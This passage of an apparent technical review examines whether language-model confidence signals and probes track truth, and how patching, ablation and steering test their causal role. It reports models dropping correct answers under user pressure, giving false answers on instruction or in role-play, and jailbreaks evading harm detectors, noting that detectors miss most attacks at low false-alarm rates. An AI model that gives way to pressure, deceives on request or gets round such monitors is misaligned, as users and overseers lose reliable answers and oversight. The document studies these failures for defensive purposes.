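Of the three signals that were almost equally good at first, only P(True) stayed good. When the model gave up a right answer, P(True) fell by 0.845 on average, so the model was repeating the user's answer while assigning a low probability to its being true. Token confidence probably got worse because a word the user has just supplied is easy to predict, whether or not it is right. Verbal confidence ranked answers better than before, but as a probability it was far too low, averaging about 10% when 44% of the model's answers were right.

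P(True) was the more fragile signal when Haller and colleagues added typos, so its success here doesn't show that it is robust in general. Tran's full comparison covers only one model and one dataset. The data confirmed neither of the two predictions Tran registered before the experiment, so these comparisons are exploratory.

When the user merely asked again, the frozen probe's score rose by 0.38 on average for the 81 wrong answers that stayed wrong, even though the model had received no new information. The score also rose when the model switched to a right answer, and fell when the model abandoned one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

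Part of that rise comes from how Tran fitted the probe. It had an AUROC of 1.000 on its own training questions, so the wrong answers started with very low scores and had little room to fall. Tran repeated the test on questions left out of the probe's training. The rise was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. For Qwen2-7B it was too small to distinguish from zero, and for Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the change was negative. Qwen2.5-14B's scores fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed.

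Even for Qwen2.5-7B, the finding has another possible explanation. A second turn may make the probe less informative, which would bring the scores of right and wrong answers closer together and, by itself, raise the scores of wrong answers. If the probe instead tracks whether the model keeps its answer, scores should also rise for right answers that it keeps, but Tran reports the unseen-question results only for answers that stayed wrong. Under either explanation, a gate with a fixed threshold would tend to release more wrong answers after a user simply repeated the question.

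Letting the model abstain worked better, but it also discarded most of the correct answers. Tran continued the conversations and told the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong and 62% of those that had stayed right. That leaves about 48 of the 195 answers, of which about 43 are right. Accuracy rises from 58% to roughly 90%, while coverage falls to a quarter.

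### Instructions to lie and roles to play

A user can also ask for false answers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements with an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions. Long and colleagues take this to mean that the model preserves the facts internally and reverses its answer in later layers.

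The probes can't establish that. Long and colleagues trained a new probe for each instruction, and in the deceptive condition the labels were the opposite of the truth. A probe could therefore predict the labels by tracking either the truth or the instructed answer, as in the ally and rival game.

Their second method was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. From about layer 10 to layer 16, the average feature values under truthful and deceptive instructions differed sharply, while those under truthful and neutral instructions were nearly the same. But each average covers true and false statements together, so the difference shows only that the activations reflected the instruction to deceive. That could happen without any change in how the model represents individual facts. The study didn't alter any activations to test what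 effect the features have.

Freezing the probe gives a clearer test. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted one to Google's Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions with no earlier conversation. It read the activation at the answer word, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. With $\phi(q, a)$ for its score on answer $a$ to question $q$, they computed

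$$\text{margin} = \sum_q [\phi(q, a_{right}) - \phi(q, a_{wrong})]$$

The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative, which means that wrong answers scored higher overall.

To separate the true answer from the expected one, as Jayabahu's mixed fitting did, they fitted another probe with opposite-day prompts in its training data. They tested it on two role-play conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about each conversation's topic.

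The chakra result is more informative than the consciousness result, because there is no agreed way to check a model's claims about its own consciousness. Gemma answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly before that conversation and none afterwards, and the probe also came to favour the wrong answers. A gate using this probe would therefore have tended to release those wrong answers. The probe had been trained on one kind of conflict between the truth and the expected answer, and that training did not generalise to the kind in this conversation.

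These reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When a script had two copies of a model argue about consciousness, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be more prone to it. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations.

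### Jailbreaks and signals of harm

To stop jailbreaks, a gate usually has to detect harmful requests rather than false answers. A correctness probe should give a high score to an accurate answer to a dangerous request, and that accuracy may be what makes the answer dangerous. A gate that releases answers likely to be correct therefore offers no protection against such requests, so developers need a separate signal for harm.

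In ordinary examples, the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a probe trained on these examples could detect either harm or the model's intention to refuse. Successful jailbreaks help distinguish the two because the model answers a harmful request. *HARC* (2026) found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in some layers, with the widest separation in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It found a similar structure in five model families.

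*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compares models' internal activity on harmful requests they refused and on jailbroken versions they complied with. About 10,000 attempts yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers, activity along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was still 56% as strong for the jailbroken version as for the plain request in Llama-2, and 72% as strong in Llama-3. These figures measure the activity's strength regardless of whether it was positive or negative, so they don't show how clearly it indicated harm.

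Detection is a better test of whether information about harm survives inside a model when it fails to refuse. Yin and colleagues built a detector that combines many of the model's internal signals and compared it with the model's own refusals on ten datasets. They used macro-F1, which penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On average, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.470 and the detector scored 0.853. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 0.797 and 0.888. The detector's score on Llama-3-8B is about level with the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained specifically to detect harmful requests. Information about harm had therefore survived in many such cases.

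Those datasets contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, unlike real traffic. Performance also varied a lot between them. The detector for Gemma-27B scored 0.966 on a collection of attacks but 0.437 on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts.

### How detectors perform at a usable threshold

If 100 out of 100,000 prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts will raise 70 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Developers therefore have to keep the false-alarm rate very low, and AUROC doesn't show how many attacks a detector catches at that rate.

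In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four chat models and twelve families of published attacks. They used a tidy collection of written instructions to set thresholds that would flag 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but not to 11.6%.

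Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back near the target, and the detectors then missed many more attacks. The results for a linear probe show the cost:

| Model | False alarms with the first threshold | Average AUROC | Attacks caught at a 5% target | Attacks caught at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
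| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The last three columns are averages over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real prompts. No internal detector on any model caught more than 41.6% of attacks at the 1% target.

Averages can hide an almost complete failure on one kind of attack. For one family of attacks on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% false-alarm target. This can happen if, for example, every attack scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold that lets 95% of harmless prompts through also lets every attack through, while one that allows 7% false alarms catches them all. Something close to this happened on Llama-2, where MTK caught 11% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%.

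MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples, so detection depends on which examples are stored. On Mistral, the share of prompts caught from one family of attacks ranged from none to all when the set was redrawn and the test prompts stayed the same. Adding examples similar to the missed attacks raised detection of that family on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered that average from 47% to 10%.

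All of these attacks were already public, and none was designed to evade the detectors. Someone who knew which detector was in use could probably design a more effective attack.

### The same answer with a different score

Attacks can also change a model's confidence signal without changing its answers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In 83 of 84 cases, the attacks made confidence worse than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

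A model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same. A model that always writes its most probable word will answer "Canberra" whether that word has a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" has 0.05, or the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.35. Its token confidence, which depends on the probability of the chosen word, is lower in the second case. The answer constrains a probe's score even less, because the score can change with any movement of the activations along the probe's direction, including movements too small to make a different word the most probable.

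Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. When Tran's users asked a question again, Qwen2.5-7B repeated 67 of its wrong answers word for word, yet the probe's score on them rose by 0.40 on average. These were training questions, which inflates the rise.

A change of confidence in the same answer isn't always a mistake. If a model says "Canberra" from memory and then reads the same answer in an atlas, its confidence ought to go up. Asking the question again adds no such evidence. Checking only that users can't talk the model out of its answers doesn't test the gate, because a shift in confidence could change which answers the gate releases even if the model never changed an answer.

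## How patching, ablation and steering test for a cause

A confidence signal is a cause of a behaviour if changing the signal, while the input stays the same, changes the behaviour in the predicted way. If a model declines questions based on its confidence, lowering the signal should make it decline more often. A signal can be readable without being a cause, just as a barometer's reading predicts rain but moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

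The input has to stay the same because a harder question can lower both a probe's score and the model's stated confidence, even if neither affects the other. The change in output also has to match a prediction, because scrambling the activations changes what a model writes too, but provides no evidence about confidence.

A gate can work with a signal that the model ignores. Whether the signal affects the model's behaviour matters more when interpreting the signal, since Levinstein and Herrmann would say that activations represent truth only if the model uses them.

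### Editing activations in a toy model

Researchers test for causes by editing activations while the model runs. The methods are easiest to compare on a toy model that states its confidence out of 100 after giving an answer:

$$\text{confidence} = 50 + 6a + 4b$$

The token just after the answer has the activation $h = (a, t)$, where $a$ carries confidence and $t$ carries the topic, which doesn't affect the model's stated confidence. A second copy of the confidence signal, $b$, reaches the output by another route. On an easy question, $h$ is (4, 2) and $b$ is 4, so the model states a confidence of 50 + 24 + 16 = 90. On a hard question, $h$ is (−4, −3) and $b$ is −4, so it states 10.

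Corrupt-and-restore patching takes three runs. The first is a clean run, in which the researcher saves the activations. In the second, the researcher spoils part of the input. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, replaced the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, so that the model could no longer assess its answer. Suppose this lowers both $a$ and $b$ to −4 on the easy question, and the stated confidence falls to 10. The third run repeats the corruption but copies the clean activation back in at one site, here the token after the answer. Now $a$ is 4 again while $b$ stays at −4, and the model states 58. The recovered fraction is

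$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{58 - 10}{90 - 10} = 0.6$$

Mean ablation starts from the clean run and replaces the activation with its average over $n$ other trials:

$$h' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

If half of those trials are easy and half are hard, the average of $a$ is 0 and the stated confidence drops from 90 to 66. Kumaran and colleagues point out that in a real model, the average of high-confidence and low-confidence activations doesn't necessarily represent medium confidence. Substituting the average only removes whatever was specific to the trial.

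Researchers can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction $u$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

With $u$ = (1, 0), the activation (4, 2) becomes (0, 2) and the model again states 66. A probe's direction rarely lines up so exactly with the confidence signal. With $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), $u \cdot h$ is 4, so the activation becomes (1.6, −1.2) and the model states 75.6. This edit removes only part of the confidence signal and also changes the topic coordinate from 2 to −1.2.

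A swap copies an activation between two uncorrupted trials. Moving the hard question's activation, (−4, −3), into the easy question lowers the stated confidence to 42, but it brings the hard question's topic along. Subspace interchange avoids this by exchanging only the part that lies along a chosen direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the one-direction version, from a donor A into a recipient B, as

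$$h_B' = h_B + (u \cdot h_A - u \cdot h_B)\,u$$

With $u$ = (1, 0) the easy question's activation becomes (−4, 2). The model still states 42, and the topic stays as it was.

Usually nobody knows $u$ in advance. Huang and colleagues use distributed alignment search, which learns it from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the hypothesis is that the model checks each limit separately. Take an item that costs 7. With limits of 5 and 10 the answer is yes, and with limits of 8 and 12 it is no, because 7 is below the lower limit. If the result of the lower-limit check is moved from the second question into the first, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will switch to no. The search adjusts the directions until interchanges produce the predicted answers as often as possible. With the directions as the rows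 of a matrix $Q$, the edit is

$$r_{new} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{base} + Q^\top Q\,r_{source}$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchanges that give the predicted answer. Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation method builds on these interchanges to predict whether an answer is correct.

Steering adds a vector $v$, often the average high-confidence activation minus the average low-confidence one, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

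$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If those averages are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), then $v$ is (8, 0). Steering the easy question with $\alpha$ = −0.25 gives a stated confidence of 78, and $\alpha$ = −0.5 gives 66. An effect that grows steadily with the steering strength and reverses with its sign is harder to attribute to general damage.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Ablating it in a clean run, or replacing it with a corrupted one, tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these tests are not mirror images. Their example is a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

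| How C depends on A and B | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | C stays broken | C breaks |
| C needs either one | C recovers | C keeps working |

A researcher who ran only one of the tests would miss A in one of the two circuits. Swaps, subspace interchange and steering are closer to tests of sufficiency, since they show whether a new value is enough to change the behaviour. They don't show that the model would fail without the signal.

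If patching a site is sufficient to restore a behaviour, the information passes through that site, but the model may have computed it earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right completion, because its clean value already includes the information the head copied.

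Patching finds different components depending on how the two runs differ. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out components that handle the person. It misses any component that represents only that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. In confidence experiments, the runs may instead differ in too many ways. If two trials differ in both answer and confidence, a patch could transfer either.

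The choice of measure can also mislead. Many studies use the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for another. Suppose this is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model, so that it favours neither answer, gives a difference of 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this measure most, but recommend checking each answer's score separately.

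### Readable but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed directions from a model's activations to test whether the model uses what a probe can read. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until none beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether the model had become worse at its own task.

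The model was BERT, an earlier language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Before any removal, it identified about 94% of words correctly from its last layer.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
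| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did no harm. Removing part of speech did a lot of harm, far more than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the harm from removal, but six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

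Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than they intended. They gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

The phrase-boundary finding has limits. These tests let BERT see the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. This suggests that BERT uses the boundaries slightly. BERT may also have used them in earlier layers. The method removes only what linear probes can find, so some boundary information may have remained. Jayabahu's attempt to erase the secret bit was inconclusive because the removal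 was incomplete.

### Controls

Any edit to an activation may disturb the output, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of an edit expected to have none. The simplest control is the same edit at a neighbouring token. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, patching the token after the answer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the token after that.

Swaps need a different comparison, because an activation taken from another trial also carries information about that trial's question. Kumaran and colleagues put high-confidence and low-confidence activations into the same recipient trials. If a low-confidence donor lowers the reported confidence in a confident trial by 20 points, and a high-confidence donor lowers it by 5, then about 15 points of the larger drop come from the donor's confidence and 5 from general disruption. They also matched donors to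 recipients by the length of the question and answer.

For steering and for the removal of directions, the usual control is a random direction of equal size. This can be too easy to beat, since a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to everything the model uses. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One draws random directions from within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. The other starts from the pairs of examples that produced the steering vector, with differences $d_1$ to $d_n$, and flips their signs at random:

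$$v_{shuffled} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

This keeps the data and the way the vector is built but breaks the consistent link to the label. It can fail when there are few pairs. For example, four pairs allow 16 combinations of signs, one of which reproduces the original vector and another its exact opposite.

A steering vector may have a larger effect than random vectors without moving the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of equal length while changing how the model had to label its answers. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original labels and 0.00 with the labels reversed. After the reversal, the effect should have stayed positive if the vectors moved only the concept, or turned negative if they moved only the label. The average of zero suggests that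 the two effects roughly cancelled. An equivalent check for confidence would change the scale, for instance so that 0 means certain and 100 means no chance.

Researchers can also check whether the edited activation resembles any that the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can cause behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use.

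Kumaran and colleagues compared edited activations with the originals by cosine and by length. Their figures show that patching, mean ablation and the weaker steering stayed within natural variation, but don't quite support their claim that every edit stayed well within it. At the layer they checked, the stronger steering gave cosines of 0.992 to 0.995, whereas 95% of natural pairs of activations had cosines of at least 0.997 or 0.998, depending on the token. A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of about 7 degrees, roughly twice the angle for 0.998. The better defence of the stronger steering is that it moved the activations at the control token just as far and had no effect there.

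Cosine treats all directions alike, although activations vary far more in some than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by using the average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of natural activations:

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Shifting one number in the activation by 5 gives a distance of 0.5 if that number's standard deviation is 10, and 5 if it is 1. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags any patched activation with a distance above 2. That threshold looks too low for a whole activation. For normally distributed activations with $d$ numbers, the average squared distance, $D^2$, is $d$, so an ordinary activation with 400 numbers has a distance of about 20.

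### Backup routes and dormant ones

Ablation understates a signal's importance when the model has another route to the same behaviour. If the toy model used whichever of $a$ and $b$ was larger, ablating either one alone on the easy question would change nothing. Real models also have backups. In GPT-2, when researchers ablate an attention head that copies a name into the answer, another head can start copying it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up for about 70% of the loss, in which case the ablation reveals only about 30% of the original head's contribution. In Magistral, a reasoning model, Kumaran and colleagues recovered confidence by patching one token, but ablating that token had no effect, probably because the written reasoning carried the same information. Ablating all the suspected routes together is a fairer test of necessity.

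The opposite error is to activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

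With an input of 1, we can patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The activations for the two inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their projections on the direction differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The projections differ only because the first unit differs between the inputs, but the patch changes the output only by activating the dormant second unit.

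Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. The model normally picks Mary. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that carry the order of the names, then patched those directions from sentences with the names reversed to make the model pick John.

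| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer did nothing useful, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference. To check for a dormant route (third row), the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights multiply by zero, then patched again. Most of the effect disappeared, so it had depended on a part with no connection to the output. They regard the residual-stream direction as a genuine success.

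In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) got much the same numbers but rejected the word "illusion". Some of their team had developed distributed alignment search. They considered a flip rate of 4.2% a failure to find anything, and pointed out that an intervention can remove a large percentage of the model's preference without changing its answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components usually contribute to one answer.

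Wu and colleagues also applied the check to the toy network's third unit, which carries the effect. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the check rejects the genuine route.

That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives 5 again. Rescaling the dormant direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the dormant direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. The check therefore can't identify the genuine route in this network, with or without rescaling. The failure may not carry over to GPT-2, because its layer has hundreds of outputs and the toy network's has one.

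Patching the whole component that contains a confidence signal is a useful safeguard against misleading results. If doing so has no effect, a strong effect from patching one direction inside the component probably doesn't reflect what the component normally does. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds extra pathways to a real model so that methods for detecting misleading interventions can be tested against a known answer.

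### Steering without a signal

Steering can succeed along a direction that the model never consults. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, adding 1 to the dormant unit raises the output by 2, although that unit carries no information in normal use. Something similar can happen in a language model because its final step is roughly additive. If $C$ converts an activation into scores for the next word, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the approximation

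$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

If $C(d)$ favours "certain", adding $d$ makes "certain" more likely regardless of what the model has computed about its answer. The paper also describes the reverse case in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, where a small neural network could read five kinds of factual concept but steering them had no effect.

A probe's direction can be especially poor for steering, because the best direction for reading a signal isn't always the one along which the signal varies. Suppose an activation's first number is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, plus some noise, and its second number is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise, so the ideal probe is (1, −1), but the difference between the class averages is (2, 0). If later layers add the two numbers together, a push along (1, −1) has no effect, while a push along (2, 0) changes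 the sum. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general formula for the probe as $\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_{true} - \mu_{false})$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class and $\mu_{true} - \mu_{false}$ is the difference between the class averages.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) measured the gap between detection and steering in Llama-3.1-70B. A linear probe separated two kinds of heading in the model's writing with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering with its direction reduced tool use less than steering with the difference of means. The model still used tools an average of 1.235 times with the probe's direction, 0.235 times with the difference of means, and 1.755 times with a probe trained on shuffled labels. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that restricting probes to directions with a large influence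 on later layers made steering much more effective and reduced detection accuracy only slightly.

If steering with a probe's direction fails, or removing that direction changes nothing, the result is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the signal. This applies to Davide and Collovà's attempt, which corrected none of Minerva's errors.

### Effects that depend on other parts

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time generally can't test whether that site's effect stays the same when other parts of the model change. Researchers often assume that it does. Suppose stated confidence follows either $50 + 6a + 4b$ or $50 + 6a + 4b + ab$, where the signals $a$ and $b$ are both 0 in the clean run. If changing one signal leaves the other at 0, $ab$ is always 0 and both rules fit every result,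 which is another case of aliasing, here between two mechanisms. Setting both signals to 2 separates the rules, because the first gives 70 and the second gives 74.

Kadu and colleagues recommend patching both sites together. They tried this on two linked attention heads in GPT-2's name task and found that changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.6% of its typical size. The simple assumption that the later head's effect doesn't depend on the earlier head was therefore roughly right in this case, though they treat the result as exploratory.

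### A patching result that settles little

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) studied how three open models respond when a user doubts established science. Llama-3.1-8B became more assertive. On climate questions, its rate of language asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 after neutral prompts to 0.185 after strongly sceptical ones. A linear probe perfectly distinguished the two kinds of prompt. However, the sceptical prompts contained extra words, so the probe may have detected the wording, and its success doesn't show that the signal it found made the model more assertive.

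To test for a cause, Cheon copied Llama's internal state from the run on the neutral prompt into the run on the sceptical prompt. This restored the neutral behaviour on 50% of all items, and on 83% of the items where the two original responses had differed. On many items, both original responses had received the top score for assertiveness, so there was nothing to restore.

This is weak evidence, because the statistical test gave p = 0.39, meaning that a patch with no effect would produce a result at least this extreme 39% of the time. Selecting only the items that differed also makes the patch look more effective. If responses vary from run to run, some of those items would have returned to the neutral score on a second attempt without any patch.

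A negative conclusion would be just as premature. Cheon had no clean positive control, an intervention that reliably shifts this behaviour and so shows that the set-up can detect an effect. Moderate-strength injections changed nothing, and full-strength injections produced only a small shift. Most responses scored near the top of the 0-to-3 scale, which could have hidden a real change. Cheon calls the result only "consistent with" a causal role for the layer and relies on the probes for the main argument.

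A more decisive version of the test would measure the rate of assertive language, which did show the original effect, and add a control patch from another sceptical run. If patching in the neutral state lowered that rate and patching in the sceptical state didn't, the general disruption of patching couldn't explain the drop.

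## Experiments on whether models use their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested in four phases whether models use their confidence to decide which questions to decline. The researchers turned SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, into four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered the same 1,000 questions under different rules. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

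### Confidence measured before the model can abstain

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. Kumaran and colleagues corrected the probability each model gave to its chosen option by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They used the constant that best matched the probabilities to the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, which makes the probabilities much less extreme.

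Confidence needs to be measured before the prompt offers abstention as a fifth option. After that, any probability assigned to abstaining reduces the probability left for the other four options, so low confidence would partly reflect the decision it is supposed to explain.

The second phase added the fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and advised the model to play safe. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence $C$ from the first phase predicted which ones, using a logistic regression:

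$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C)$$

The fitted $\beta_C$ was −4.87, so near the middle of the curve, an extra 0.1 of confidence lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. On a measure of fit from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), confidence alone scored 0.106, compared with 0.019 for question difficulty, 0.017 for the wording of the question, and 0.005 for the closeness of the match with Wikipedia articles.

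Confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention, but it left most of the variation unexplained. The other predictors were also fairly crude. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which all got a score of zero, and the ten numbers summarising each question's wording kept only 23% of the variation in a fuller description. Some feature of the text that these predictors missed could still influence both confidence and abstention.

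The regression also gives an implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77% for GPT-4o, but this figure depends heavily on which other predictors the regression includes. With confidence alone, their published coefficients give 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. The slope, which shows whether abstention follows confidence, changes much less, from −4.87 with confidence alone to −5.26 with every predictor included.

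| Model | Right when forced to answer | Declined | Right among answers given | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

(The fourth column follows from the paper's shares of right and wrong answers. Its text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen.)

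None of these models was very good at choosing which of its own answers to withhold. When GPT-4o could abstain, its right answers fell from 637 to 300 and its wrong answers from 363 to 134, so it kept about 47% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. A model can act on its confidence and still abstain badly, either because the confidence is inaccurate or because the model applies a poor threshold.

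### Steering the decision to abstain

The third phase was the intervention. It needed access to activations, so it used only Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues ran the abstention prompt on a separate set of questions and computed a margin for each one:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{abstain}$$

Here $C_i$ is the model's confidence in option $i$. They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with large margins and 25 with small ones, and computed a vector as the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. Because all 50 answers were correct, the vector can't simply separate right from wrong. They then added or subtracted it while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

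Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The rate changed steadily with steering strength in both directions, which is evidence against the effect being due to general damage to the model.

A mediation analysis then estimated how the steering worked. This kind of analysis asks how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Kumaran and colleagues considered two routes. The first is a shift in confidence from abstaining to the answers:

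$$M_1 = \Delta \max_i C_i - \Delta C_{abstain}$$

The second route is a change in the decision rule, meaning the steered model declines more or less often at the same confidence level. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to the first route and 26.2% to the second.

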